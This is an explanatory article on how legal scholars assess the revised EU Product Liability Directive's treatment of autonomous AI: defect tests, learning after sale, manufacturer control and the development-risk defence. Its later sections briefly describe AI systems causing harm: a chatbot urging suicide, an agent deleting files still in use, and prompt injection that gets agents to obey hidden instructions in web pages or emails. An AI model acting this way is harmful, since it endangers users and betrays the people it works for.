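# Legal scholars on whether the revised EU Product Liability Directive handles autonomous AI

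## What does the revised directive change, and who has assessed it?

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products do. In the European Union, an injured person who sues a manufacturer has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between the two, but not fault. If a robot lawnmower runs over a gardener's foot, the gardener must show that the mower lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, whether or not its engineers were careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, though the term overstates it a little, since the claimant must still prove a defect. Much of the argument about AI concerns that requirement.

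The EU has had common product liability rules since 1985, when it adopted a directive, a law that tells each member state what to write into its national law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Legal scholars disagree about how well it will work for AI systems that keep learning after sale and act without being told what to do next.

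### From the 1985 directive to the new one

The Commission, the EU's executive, began discussing the 1985 directive in the late 1960s and published drafts in 1976 and 1979, but the directive became law only six years after the second draft. Wagner recounts in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024) that the dispute was over whether liability should depend on fault. Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official in charge, took his ideas from Roger Traynor, a Californian judge. Traynor had argued in 1944 that an accident falls heavily on the consumer who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against all such accidents and add the cost to the price. Everyone who buys the product then pays a little to compensate the few it injures, and compensation doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer did anything wrong.

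Industry resisted strict liability and won a compromise. The original directive was called strict liability, but several of its rules came close to a test of carelessness. Courts had to judge a product by the safety people could expect when it went on the market. Under the development-risk defence, manufacturers were not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Victims bore the first €500 of any property damage, and member states could cap a manufacturer's total liability. The new directive abolishes the €500 threshold and the caps but keeps the development-risk defence, which matters rather more for AI.

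The 1985 directive drew little attention for decades. Victims in most member states at first ignored it because national law already gave them other ways to claim, according to *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, which Koch, Borghetti and colleagues wrote for an independent body that drafts proposals for European law reform. Software created uncertainty about the directive, which applied to movable things and electricity. Lawyers commonly assumed that a program installed in a washing machine before sale was part of the machine. But Koch and colleagues found no clear answer on whether a victim could sue the program's developer directly, or on what happened if the fault arrived in an update two years later.

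In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators, the people and firms that run AI systems. Two Commission departments disagreed about whether to follow, and the Commission eventually chose to reform manufacturers' liability instead. On 28 September 2022 it published drafts of the new product liability directive (the 2022 proposal) and an AI Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove.

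The legislators then moved quickly. Parliament, Council and Commission agreed on a text by the end of 2023, Parliament approved it in March 2024, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 23 October 2024. Wagner finds it mysterious that industry gave up its hard-won caps without visible resistance. One explanation he offers is that the flood of claims industry feared in the 1980s never came. Another is that Europe now imports most of its consumer electronics, tools and toys, so the law mainly burdens manufacturers elsewhere. Both are guesses, and the second would not explain the silence of carmakers, which still manufacture in Europe.

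The speed also left scholars little time to influence the text. Much of what they wrote concerns the 2022 proposal, whose Articles 6, 8, 9 and 10 became Articles 7, 9, 10 and 11 of the law.

### What the new text adds for AI

Software now counts as a product whether the customer gets it on a device, as a download or from the cloud. Clemens Danda, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center's institute for AI safety, points out in the introduction to *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025), edited by Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, that most commentators already thought the 1985 directive covered software. So the change mostly settles that question rather than creating a new liability, though Danda expects it to make claims against software makers more effective. Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. The directive also covers "related services",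 which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The manufacturer is liable for them as it would be for a physical part, as long as they are under its control.

A product's ability to learn now bears on whether it is defective. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, listed the effect of any ability "to continue to learn after deployment" among the circumstances for courts to consider. Article 7 of the directive keeps learning on that list but gives no formula for weighing it against the other circumstances. The disputes over the right test for defect begin with this omission.

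The revised directive also makes the moment of sale less important. A manufacturer remains responsible for a product's safety for as long as it can alter the product through updates or connected services. Wagner sees this principle, that liability follows control, as the basis of the whole reform. He gives the example of a self-driving car, where the manufacturer that designed the software, rather than the driver, controls speed and direction. In his view, the manufacturer will choose the right level of caution only if it bears the full cost of the accidents.

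This argument is convincing for a car that takes no instruction beyond a destination. It is less convincing for an AI agent that a business connects to its own data and assigns tasks to, because the business, as operator, keeps a real share of the control. Wagner's principle seems to call for some operator liability too, which the directive leaves to national law.

The directive also helps claimants prove their case. Someone injured by a machine-learning system can rarely find out what went wrong inside it. Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and under Article 10, it must in some situations presume the defect, the causal link or both. According to Danda's summary, contributors to the volume edited by Ebers and colleagues largely agree that these rules create uncertainties of their own, though some of the rules resemble what national courts were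 already doing.

Some of the other changes apply to every kind of product. Online platforms and fulfilment firms, which store and ship goods for others, can now be liable under certain conditions, which helps when the manufacturer is outside the EU. The destruction or corruption of private data now counts as damage. Danda thinks this could go further than the legislators intended, since the text does not clearly limit the kinds of data it protects. On that reading, if faulty software wipes out a digital asset, the owner might recover a loss that courts would earlier have treated as pure economic loss (financial loss without injury or damage to property). Danda also finds nothing in the reform on whom to sue when a decentralised system causes the harm.

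### When the rules start to apply

The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that 2026 date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, including an AI system that went on sale in 2025, at least in the version sold then.

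Germany narrowly met the directive's deadline. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), had its first reading in the Bundestag, the German parliament, on 4 March 2026, according to *Germany* (2026) by the law firm A&O Shearman. The Bundestag passed it in October. The law applies from 9 December and is the first full overhaul of German product liability law since 1989, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on the technology news site ifun.de. Nicolas expects that the courts will have to decide when a software error warrants compensation.

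As of early December 2026, the directive does not yet apply to any product, so everything the scholars have written about its effect on AI is prediction.

### The scholars and the texts they assessed

Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, has followed the reform the longest. He reviewed the Commission's proposals in 2022, the negotiated text in 2024, and the adopted directive in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0* (2025). He also gave the Bundestag a written statement on the German bill. Overall, he views the directive favourably. He calls it a complete overhaul and thinks the Commission was right to concentrate on manufacturers.

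Wagner's main complaint, which has little to do with AI, is that the directive still treats product liability as consumer protection and excludes property used only for business. He sees no good reason for this exclusion. If a faulty control program damages a factory's machines, the factory must rely on national law, while a homeowner with the same problem can use the directive. Wagner expects the two sets of rules to continue side by side, as they have since 1985.

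Martin Ebers, who teaches IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, asks in a chapter of *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* whether the adopted directive will enable follow-on claims in AI law. These are private suits based on a breach of regulation. The book, which grew out of a Munich conference in July 2024, also has chapters on France, Germany, Spain and Switzerland.

Philipp Hacker, of the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), assessed the two 2022 proposals together, and in 2024 wrote a study of the AI Liability Directive for the European Parliament's research service. Georg Borges of Saarland University and Gerald Spindler of Göttingen also wrote on the 2022 product liability proposal. Spindler died in 2023, before the text was final, so his objections may concern wording that legislators later changed.

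### What the European Law Institute asked for

The European Law Institute (ELI) was working on the reform before the Commission had a draft. Christian Twigg-Flesner of the University of Warwick prepared its first contribution, *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age*, which dates from January 2021 (citations sometimes give 2022). Twigg-Flesner wanted to keep the basic mechanism of the 1985 directive, a clear and simple route to compensation, and to balance the protection of victims against room for innovation. He also wanted the law to fit better with neighbouring rules on product safety and consumer sales, where terms such as "producer" and "defective" did not match. He proposed widening the definition of a product to include goods with digital elements, digital content supplied on its own, and certain digital services.

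A working group under Bernhard Koch built on this in January 2022, in the response to the Commission's consultation. Koch and colleagues saw no need to define AI separately, because it would count as a product once software did. They wanted the same treatment for software that customers use over the internet without buying a copy, since its developer plays much the same role as one who sells a program and keeps updating it. They also argued that victims should not have to prove whether a flaw was there from the start or came with an update, a distinction that could decide the case under the 1985 directive.

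They were more cautious about giving AI victims special advantages. They asked why someone hit by a self-driving car should have an easier claim than someone hit by an ordinary one. There might be good reasons, but the legislator would have to provide them. They also pointed out that, even after a reform, product liability would not cover a person rejected by a biased recruitment system, because that person has suffered no injury or property damage.

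The third document, the European Law Institute's *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022), was a complete alternative law, though the ELI modestly presented it as a toolbox. It had detailed provisions on updates, refurbished goods and online marketplaces, but left open whether AI should have any special role. Christiane Wendehorst, the ELI's scientific director, had written a first version that the group had no time to discuss before the consultation closed. The group reworked it, and the ELI's council approved the result on 5 July 2022, less than three months before the Commission published its own proposal.

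The European Law Institute (ELI) was mostly pleased with the Commission's proposal. Its January 2023 feedback, *European Commission's Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive*, welcomed the extension to digital products and AI, the attention to updates after sale, and the bar on member states setting stricter or looser rules of their own. Its criticisms often concerned claims between companies. If a carmaker compensated a victim and then sought to recover the money from the software supplier, the proposal left that dispute to national laws, which differ a great deal. The ELI wanted at least common rules on evidence and time limits.

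The final directive only partly matches what the ELI requested. It covers software, updates and online platforms, as the ELI had asked, but the Commission's own expert reports also supported these additions, so they cannot be credited to the ELI alone. The legislators went further on data than the ELI had advised. Koch and colleagues did not want the maker of a navigation device to be liable for the map data it receives, whereas recital 17 of the directive gives a continuous supply of traffic data as an example of a related service. The directive protects only individuals, while the ELI's draft also protected companies.

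The biggest ELI proposal to be rejected was a separate chapter that would have let victims sue a company for breaching its duties under product safety or market surveillance law, as well as for a defective product. The ELI saw this as an alternative to the Commission's plan of two directives. The Commission kept to its plan and then withdrew the second directive, so the EU has neither that directive nor the separate claim the ELI proposed. Under the new law, breach of a safety rule serves as evidence of a defect. Article 10 requires courts to presume a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, but the victim still has to bring a defective product claim.

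Danda sees a drawback in tying liability to safety law in this way, because the two do not always place responsibility on the same company. Under the EU's AI Act, which regulates the safety of AI systems, a company that changes a system's intended purpose can take over responsibility from the original provider. Article 7 of the directive covers any use the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, not just the intended one. Danda worries that the maker of a versatile AI system could define the system's purpose narrowly and so escape more liability than the directive was meant to allow.

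## When does an autonomous AI system count as defective?

Under Article 7(1) of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that EU or national law requires. The directive lists nine circumstances for courts to consider but doesn't rank them. In the Council of the European Union's final text, Recital 30 of the preamble calls for "an objective analysis" of what the public at large, rather than the particular victim, may expect. The product's usefulness doesn't count either, so a translation program isn't defective merely because it translates clumsily.

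Under what lawyers call the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The test is awkward for new technology because most people have no settled idea of how often it is acceptable for a self-driving car to crash or a diagnostic program to miss a tumour. A court must therefore largely decide for itself what they may expect.

### May courts weigh safety against cost?

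Wagner thinks that judging whether a product is defective requires weighing the cost of precautions. Reviewing the 2022 proposal, he pointed out that a survey of public expectations would not help, because most people simply expect "safety" and have never thought about how much of it they want or what it would add to the price. Since no product can be perfectly safe, he argued, someone must decide which precautions are worth their cost. He reached the same conclusion about the negotiated text in 2024, relying partly on provisions written from the manufacturer's point of view, such as the reference to reasonably foreseeable use and the rule in Article 7(3) that a better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective. These provisions are compatible with weighing costs, but none mentions cost, and legislators who wanted such a test could have written it into the law.

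Under the 1985 directive, national courts disagreed about whether to weigh a product's costs and benefits when deciding if it was defective. Germany's Federal Court of Justice did so in a 2009 case about airbags, and the English High Court leaned toward doing so in 2016, before the United Kingdom left the EU. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, refused to do so for medicines, in decisions that Wagner dates to 2012 and 2013. A medicine can help most patients and badly injure a few, and under the French approach the manufacturer cannot cite the benefits to most patients as a defense against the claims of the injured. Someone injured by an AI system that benefits most people could ask a court to take the same approach.

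The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) treats the matter as open until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it. It also suggests a reading of Article 7 that would avoid the weighing. A court could look only at how the software behaves and decide whether it poses a risk that the public may reasonably expect it not to pose. The claimant would not have to show that the developers could have built it differently, which would be very hard with a large machine-learning model. But the institute recommends caution with this reading because software always contains some errors.

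The weighing Wagner has in mind is the risk-utility test, which he says most US states have adopted. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented more harm than it cost:

C < (n₀ − n₁) × L

n₀ and n₁ are the expected numbers of accidents a year with the existing design and the alternative, and L is the average loss per accident. The right-hand side is therefore the yearly harm the alternative would prevent. C is the yearly cost of the alternative, including any loss of usefulness, such as longer journeys in a car that brakes more cautiously. If the inequality holds, the manufacturer should have chosen the alternative. Where no reasonable precaution would remove the risk, Wagner also requires the product's benefits to exceed the cost of making it plus the harm it still causes.

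### Why most AI cases concern design

Lawyers distinguish flaws in manufacture, design and instructions. A manufacturing flaw affects one unit or batch, and a court can find it by comparing the product with the manufacturer's specifications. A design flaw affects every copy, so the court has no sound copy to compare and needs some standard for how safe the design should have been.

Hacker (2023) argues in *The European AI Liability Directives* that most AI cases will involve design defects, because every device runs the same model. An interrupted download might leave one device with an incomplete program, but a model that confuses trucks with bridges, or fails to recognise the faces of people above a certain age, does so in every copy.

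A single finding of defect could be very expensive under Recital 30, which allows a court to treat a product as defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. The recital introduces this rule in the context of life-sustaining medical devices. But copies of one AI model resemble each other more closely than any two pacemakers do, and if courts extend the rule to software, one lost case could establish that every copy is defective.

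### Comparing a system with a person, or judging the whole fleet

Hacker attributes the human-comparison test to Christian Gomille and Georg Borges, who wrote about liability for self-driving cars in 2015 and 2016. Under this test, an AI system is defective if it made a mistake that an average human would have avoided. Both were interpreting the 1985 directive's definition of a defect, so their articles don't show what they think of the new one.

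The test fits the wording of Article 7 fairly well. People who share the road with a self-driving car know roughly what a competent driver can do, and can fairly expect the car not to hit something any driver would have seen. As Hacker concedes, the test also gives manufacturers a reason to look for strange failures and remove them. Autonomous systems are prone to such failures. A blog article, *Defectiveness of Autonomous Systems and Development Risk Defence*, describes them as fast and accurate in many respects but brittle, and liable to errors that even a reckless person would not make.

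Hacker nevertheless rejects the test. He finds it hard to apply and arbitrary, since the victim's injury is the same whether or not a human would have made the same mistake. It can also be too lenient. Suppose a car with radar hits a pedestrian in fog too thick for any human driver to have seen him. If the test is applied literally, the car is not defective, even if a small software change would have let it stop in time.

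Under the system-wide test, a court looks at the performance of all deployed copies, regardless of what happened in the particular accident. Hacker supports this approach and cites earlier work by Wagner and by Mark Geistfeld of New York University, who outlined the idea and its limits in 2017. The best argument for it is that developers usually train a model centrally and then install it in many devices. The model's safety therefore depends on decisions about the whole fleet, and liability should influence those decisions.

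Hacker's main example is based on a crash in May 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot drove into a large truck crossing an intersection, killing the person in the car. According to Hacker, the system had mistaken the truck for a distant bridge. He then imagines a driving system that still makes this mistake in rare conditions but causes 90% fewer accidents than human drivers. Its makers could remove the error, but only at considerable cost.

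An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 serious accidents a year over the distance the fleet covers. The system causes 100, and in five of them it mistakes a truck for a bridge. If the average loss is €2 million per accident, a redesign that prevented those five accidents without causing new ones would save €10 million a year.

| Test | Redesign costs €40 million a year | Redesign costs €4 million a year |
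|---|---|---|
| Human-comparison | Defective | Defective |
| System-wide, measured against average drivers | Not defective | Not defective |
| Risk-utility | Not defective | Defective |
| Consumer-expectations, without weighing costs | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Hacker worries that the human-comparison test would deter manufacturers too much, but the danger looks modest with these numbers. A manufacturer facing a €40 million redesign would rather pay €10 million in damages and leave the system unchanged. The test would therefore add the cost of five accidents to the price of a fleet that prevents 900, without forcing a wasteful redesign. The worry becomes more serious if a finding of defect also leads to a recall, or if courts find so many unusual errors that the damages multiply.

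If the redesign costs €40 million, the risk-utility test leaves the victims of the five collisions without compensation under the directive, even though a human driver would probably have avoided the collisions. Some scholars would prevent this result by making manufacturers liable even when the product isn't defective.

### Hacker's rule

The whole fleet's performance still has to be compared with something, and Hacker rejects the average human as the sole benchmark. If beating the average driver were enough, product liability law would give a manufacturer no reason to improve a car that already did so. Conversely, a system that performs worse than a doctor may still be valuable where patients would otherwise see no doctor. His own rule, written for the 2022 proposal, therefore has several steps.

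Hacker would have courts begin with technical standards for the industry concerned. If a suitable standard exists, it would decide whether the product is defective, or at least protect a manufacturer that complies with it. Spindler also proposed defining defects by comparison with technical standards, though he acknowledged that many of the necessary standards did not exist yet. This approach is attractive because developers would know in advance what the law required, and claimants would know what they had to show.

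The adopted directive offers limited support for the view that a product is not defective if it meets safety requirements, since Article 7(2) lists those requirements as one of nine relevant circumstances. Wagner notes that in most national systems, complying with safety regulation does not rule out liability, and he would be surprised if the directive had changed that for products. He thinks such a change would be especially unwise for AI, because the AI Act's requirements are general and mostly procedural, such as those on transparency and human oversight, and a developer could meet them and still sell a car that confuses trucks with bridges.

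Article 7(1) now mentions the safety required by law, and the European Law Institute thinks this may help victims where specific safety rules for software exist and a product breaks them. Wagner expects no real change. He would count only rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, as with the presumption in Article 10, so a diesel car that breaches emissions law would not be defective for the purposes of a road accident.

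Where no technical standard exists, Hacker compares the system with human performance. If the system does worse than people on average, the court presumes a defect. To rebut this presumption, the manufacturer must show that people are safer with the system than they were without it, for instance through a randomised trial in which doctors review the program's recommendations. It must also show that no reasonable alternative design was available, and warn users of the errors that remain. Hacker adds that a hospital cannot justify a mediocre diagnostic system by pointing to a staff shortage if it could realistically hire people who would serve patients better.

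Hacker devised this presumption, and Article 10 of the directive does not include it. A court could still treat poor performance as strong evidence of a defect under Article 7.

If the system outperforms people, it is not presumed defective, but the manufacturer must still adopt any reasonable alternative design and warn of errors it cannot reasonably remove. The product must also do more good than harm to society, which excludes systems built to deceive or manipulate. Hacker does not want courts to treat every system except the safest as defective, because that would give a single company the whole market. Article 7(3) supports him on this point.

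For the truck and the bridge, Hacker's rule gives the same verdicts as the risk-utility test if the manufacturer has warned users. The outcome depends on the cost of the redesign, even though the fleet is far safer than human drivers. Hacker's rule seems the most defensible of the available standards, but national courts can apply it only if the Court of Justice allows them to weigh costs.

The role of warnings is more doubtful. In *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that under US law, consumers who are adequately warned of inherent dangers do not expect a product to be free of all risk, so harm caused by an AI system is not necessarily a malfunction. EU law leaves less room for this argument. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side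 effect. Warnings in a manual also do not reach bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car.

### Is average performance the right measure?

Miriam Buiten starts from the economic idea that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Her working paper, *Product Liability for Defective AI* (2023), proposes different liability standards for different types of defect, with a risk-utility test based on the design of the AI system. Courts would have to decide what failure rate is acceptable and how closely users should monitor the system.

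Buiten sees a problem with judging defectiveness by average performance under EU law. Courts have sometimes held that the public may expect more safety than a product statistically provides, so a manufacturer could lose even after proving that its system is safer than what it replaced. An average can also hide a change in the kind of error. Medical AI tends to miss fewer cases of disease than doctors do but raises more false alarms, and whether that is an improvement depends on the disease and the consequences of a false alarm.

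Public expectations are also an unstable guide to whether a system is defective. While people distrust AI, they expect little of it, so a court that followed their expectations would apply a lenient standard. If people later came to trust AI too much, the standard would become stricter even if the technology had not changed. Buiten prefers the risk-utility test because it lets a court examine what the manufacturer did, including how it tested the system and which alternatives it considered.

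However, that test gives companies a reason not to investigate safer algorithms, because a claimant can use evidence that a company considered one and decided against it. Buiten also notes that a safer design may not exist. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, regulators may have to keep the system off the market until someone develops a safer one.

Many systems still depend on a person to supervise them, which makes their safety harder to calculate. A car may perform well when its driver pays attention and badly when the driver looks at a phone. Recital 31 of the directive treats foreseeable lapses of concentration as part of a product's reasonably foreseeable use. A manufacturer therefore can't assume perfect supervision, and a car that never alerts an inattentive driver may be defective even if its instructions tell the driver to watch the road.

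In 2019, before the reform, Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a professor of private law at Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas, questioned whether the consumer-expectations test could sensibly be applied to AI at all. Something has plainly gone wrong with a tyre that bursts, but an AI system that makes a harmful decision may be working exactly as its developers built it, and one bad decision reveals little about whether the overall design was poor.

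Borghetti also co-wrote the 2026 European Law Institute paper, which argues that errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable, whereas defects in traditional products are the exception. An accident therefore does not prove a defect, because the public is entitled to expect a certain level of safety, not perfection. The institute expects national courts to decide what that level is, since the Court of Justice interprets the definition of a defect but does not apply it to the facts of a case.

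Defectiveness is harder to judge in some of the institute's examples than in others. One is a companion chatbot that urges a lonely user towards suicide. Few judges would need accident statistics to conclude that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to do that. Another is an app that examines photographs of skin and wrongly tells a user with cancer not to worry. No such app can be right every time, so a court would have to decide how many missed cancers are too many. Rapid technical progress makes this harder, because an error rate that was acceptable when the app went on sale may look poor two years later.

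## Does the directive cover what AI systems learn and do after sale?

Under the 1985 directive, courts judged a product by its condition when the manufacturer first put it on the market. Wagner explains that the manufacturer had no control over what happened next, such as damage in transit, misuse by the owner, or wear. But an AI system may still change years after sale, because it learns from use or because its manufacturer updates its software.

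### Learning after release

Article 7(2)(c) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. Whether this ability makes a product defective depends on what the learning can lead to. Hacker gives the example of a self-driving car whose steering software learns an aggressive style from nearby human drivers. He would have the manufacturer keep this adaptation below a certain level of risk, above which the car would be defective. Developers of a chatbot that learns from its users would likewise have to filter its input. Microsoft did not manage this with Tay, which picked up racist language on Twitter in 2016.

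Hacker and the European Law Institute both trace harmful learning to a design choice. A model keeps learning after release only if its developers decided beforehand to let it. A court can therefore treat the hazardous ability to learn as the defect, and the manufacturer can't argue that the product had no defect when it was released. Hacker thought the 1985 directive should already be read this way.

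He also points out that many models don't learn after release, because their developers stop training them and ship a fixed version. This makes the legal question easier, since any flaw in the model was there from the start, however late it appears. A driving system that first mistakes a truck for a bridge in 2029 could have made the same mistake in 2027.

AI agents fall somewhere in between, because information they keep in memory can change their behaviour while the underlying model stays the same. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review systems that plan over many steps, use outside tools and keep information in memory. They warn that compromised information in an agent's memory can carry over from one session to the next. Article 7(2)(c) seems wide enough to cover such changes in behaviour. The design-choice argument applies here too, since developers decide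 what an agent may remember and how it may use that information.

### How long the manufacturer stays in control

If a manufacturer keeps control of a product after sale, Article 7(2)(e) moves the date at which courts judge the product's safety to when the manufacturer gives up that control. Article 4(5) defines control broadly. A manufacturer has control if it makes or approves changes to the product, or is merely able to supply updates.

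A company that runs a model on its own servers will usually still control it when an accident happens. The directive gives no date for assessing the system in that case, but the natural reading is that the court should judge it as it was at the time of the accident. The manufacturer then has to keep up with what the public may expect, although Article 7(3) still protects it from a claim based only on the existence of a better version.

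Under the later-defect defence in Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it marketed the product. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software (including updates), a related service, a substantial modification, or a lack of updates needed for safety, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. If a care robot works safely for three years and then injures its owner because of a bad update the manufacturer controlled, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by pointing to those three years.

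Wagner concludes that manufacturers have an implied duty to supply safety updates. Recital 51 states the opposite, which puzzles him, because a company that must pay for the harm caused by a missing update effectively has that duty. Owners still need a contract claim to demand an update, because the directive offers damages only once someone is hurt. Hacker found the same duty in the 2022 proposal and approved of its limit to safety, since he saw no reason for liability law to make developers add new functions.

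The directive leaves out the wider duties of product safety law, such as monitoring products in use and warning customers of new risks. This makes little difference for a connected AI system, because the manufacturer is liable for defects that arise under its control even if it didn't monitor the system. It matters more for a device that the manufacturer can no longer reach. For example, a robot lawnmower that works offline might learn over several summers to ignore its obstacle sensor, because tall grass keeps setting it off. Article 11(2) wouldn't help someone injured by the mower. They would have to argue that a mower able to learn to ignore its sensor was already defective when it was sold.

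Wagner's principle that liability follows control also protects companies. If a user connects a product to an online service without the service provider's consent, the provider isn't liable for what follows. A manufacturer also doesn't consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or recommending a brand, as the European Law Institute notes from Recital 18. This matters for agents, because people connect them to many outside tools. The agent's manufacturer might not be liable for a faulty tool that a user chose. But under Article 7(2)(d), when deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, so an agent that handles a faulty tool unsafely could itself be defective.

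A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it, is also treated as a manufacturer. This could include a firm that retrains a general model to give medical advice. The firm is not liable if it proves that the defect lies in a part it did not change, but with a retrained neural network it may be impossible to tell whether that is the case.

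Under Article 17, the right to compensation expires ten years after the product went on the market, even if the manufacturer still controls it. The limit is 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, and neither limit applies if the victim has already sued. Only a substantial modification starts a new period. An AI system that changes through hundreds of small updates could therefore stop being covered by the directive even if little of its original code remains.

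### Harm that nobody foresaw

Wagner reads the directive as covering only harm that was reasonably foreseeable when the manufacturer marketed the product or, if it kept control of the product, when that control ended. If he is right, liability depends heavily on how precisely the harm must have been foreseeable. Syed and colleagues describe a failure in which an agent deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". Any developer could predict that an agent with permission to delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones, but hardly any would predict that exact mistake on a particular customer's computer.

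Hacker argues for the broader description because, even if individual AI outputs may be unforeseeable, it is foreseeable that unforeseeable outputs will occur. He worried less about the definition of a defect than about causation, which the directive leaves largely to national law. German courts, for example, ask whether an event was generally likely to cause such harm or did so only in very peculiar and improbable circumstances. A manufacturer could argue that an agent's strange behaviour is such a circumstance. Hacker wanted the legislators to state that compensation includes harm from an AI system's unforeseeable acts, but the adopted text has no such provision. However, national rules on causation must not undermine the effectiveness of the directive, as the Court of Justice held in a 2017 case against the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur.

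The wording of Article 7 only partly supports Wagner's view. The clauses on how people use the product and on the effect of other products refer to foreseeability, but the clause on learning, which covers the effect of "any ability" to learn, does not. A claimant could argue that the legislators left it out on purpose. Wagner's view rests on the structure of the directive as a whole, especially its defences, so the Court of Justice could accept or reject it.

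The dispute may not matter much for common kinds of failure. Syed and colleagues describe one, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an agent obeys them. In one test of 30 agents that use tools, attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model. After results like these, a manufacturer can't plausibly call such an attack unforeseeable. Under Article 13, the attacker's contribution, as a third party, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim either.

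### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The development-risk defence, now in Article 11(1)(e), raises a similar problem. To use it, a manufacturer must prove that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The Court of Justice held in 1997 that this means the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. The new directive extends this test to the whole time the product is under the manufacturer's control. If, two years after release, researchers publish a way to find the defect, a manufacturer that still controls the system cannot use the defence for later accidents.

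Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), traces the defence to thalidomide, a drug that German doctors prescribed to pregnant women from 1957 and that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies there. He argues that the defence should rarely apply to AI because manufacturers know that AI systems can behave unpredictably, which makes unpredictability an inherent risk of the product rather than an unknown one.

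This is a good answer to a manufacturer that pleads only that AI is unpredictable. Izquierdo Grau goes further and claims that a self-driving car's decisions are fairly predictable because they are based on data from the whole fleet. That is less convincing, since knowing what data a model learned from isn't enough to predict how it will react to an unusual scene. A manufacturer could also admit that it expected some errors but insist that no available test would have revealed this one. The strength of that argument depends on the test for defect. If the court judges the performance of the whole fleet, the manufacturer can measure the accident rate and will find it hard to argue that a poor rate was undiscoverable.

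The Commission's 2022 proposal would have made the defence available in every member state. EU legislators instead let states keep their existing exclusions. Article 18 also allows new exclusions for specific categories of products if they are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state could therefore try to exclude the defence for some kinds of AI, but it would have to notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion. When the Council suggested this option, Izquierdo Grau warned that manufacturers of the same AI product could face different liability in different countries.

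Sources conflict on which states exclude the defence. Wagner writes that most do, with France, Spain and Germany as the notable exceptions, but the national bills suggest otherwise. Of the seven countries whose positions are given in Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from June, only Finland rejects the defence altogether. Czechia, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden planned to keep it. Hungary keeps it but limits its use for pharmaceuticals, and the German bill made an exception for genetic engineering.

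Wagner's three exceptions are also only partial. Izquierdo Grau reports that Spain already excluded the defence for medicines and food, and that France and Germany did so for blood products or pharmaceuticals. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the German bill leaves certain medicines to a separate law, which probably explains why accounts of Germany differ. Wagner therefore seems wrong about the majority, at least for exclusions that cover all products. None of the partial exclusions concerns AI, so among the seven countries only Finland would deny the defence to an AI developer.

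In 2023, Hacker proposed keeping the defence, so as not to discourage innovation, but adding an EU-wide fund for people injured by undiscoverable defects. Victims would have to show that they would have had a claim without the defence, and the fund would pay less to those who were partly at fault. Hacker thought it unjust to leave the loss with users, who are no better able than the manufacturer to detect such a defect. He also argued that the fund would not make manufacturers careless, because they cannot take precautions against a defect that nobody can find.

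That last point holds only if knowledge does not advance. A company that must pay for defects no one can yet discover has a reason to fund research into discovering them, and AI developers are among the few organisations that can do this research on their own models. A fund would weaken that incentive unless developers paid into it according to their record.

The adopted directive has a much weaker version of Hacker's idea. Article 8(5) allows but does not require member states to use or create national compensation schemes for victims who can't recover damages because nobody is liable or because the liable companies are insolvent. These schemes should preferably be funded without public money.

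### Is it software or a service?

None of these rules applies to services as such, and it is hard to say whether a company supplies software or a service when people use a chatbot on its servers. The European Law Institute took up this question in June 2026, as thousands of people in the United States were suing social media and chatbot companies. It tentatively proposes asking who is mainly using the software. Someone who drives her own car is using a product, while a taxi passenger is buying a service from a company that uses one. The institute suggests four criteria:

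- who chose this software for the task instead of some other means
- who decides when and how often it runs
- who enters the prompts, commands or other data
- who has the main responsibility for checking the output

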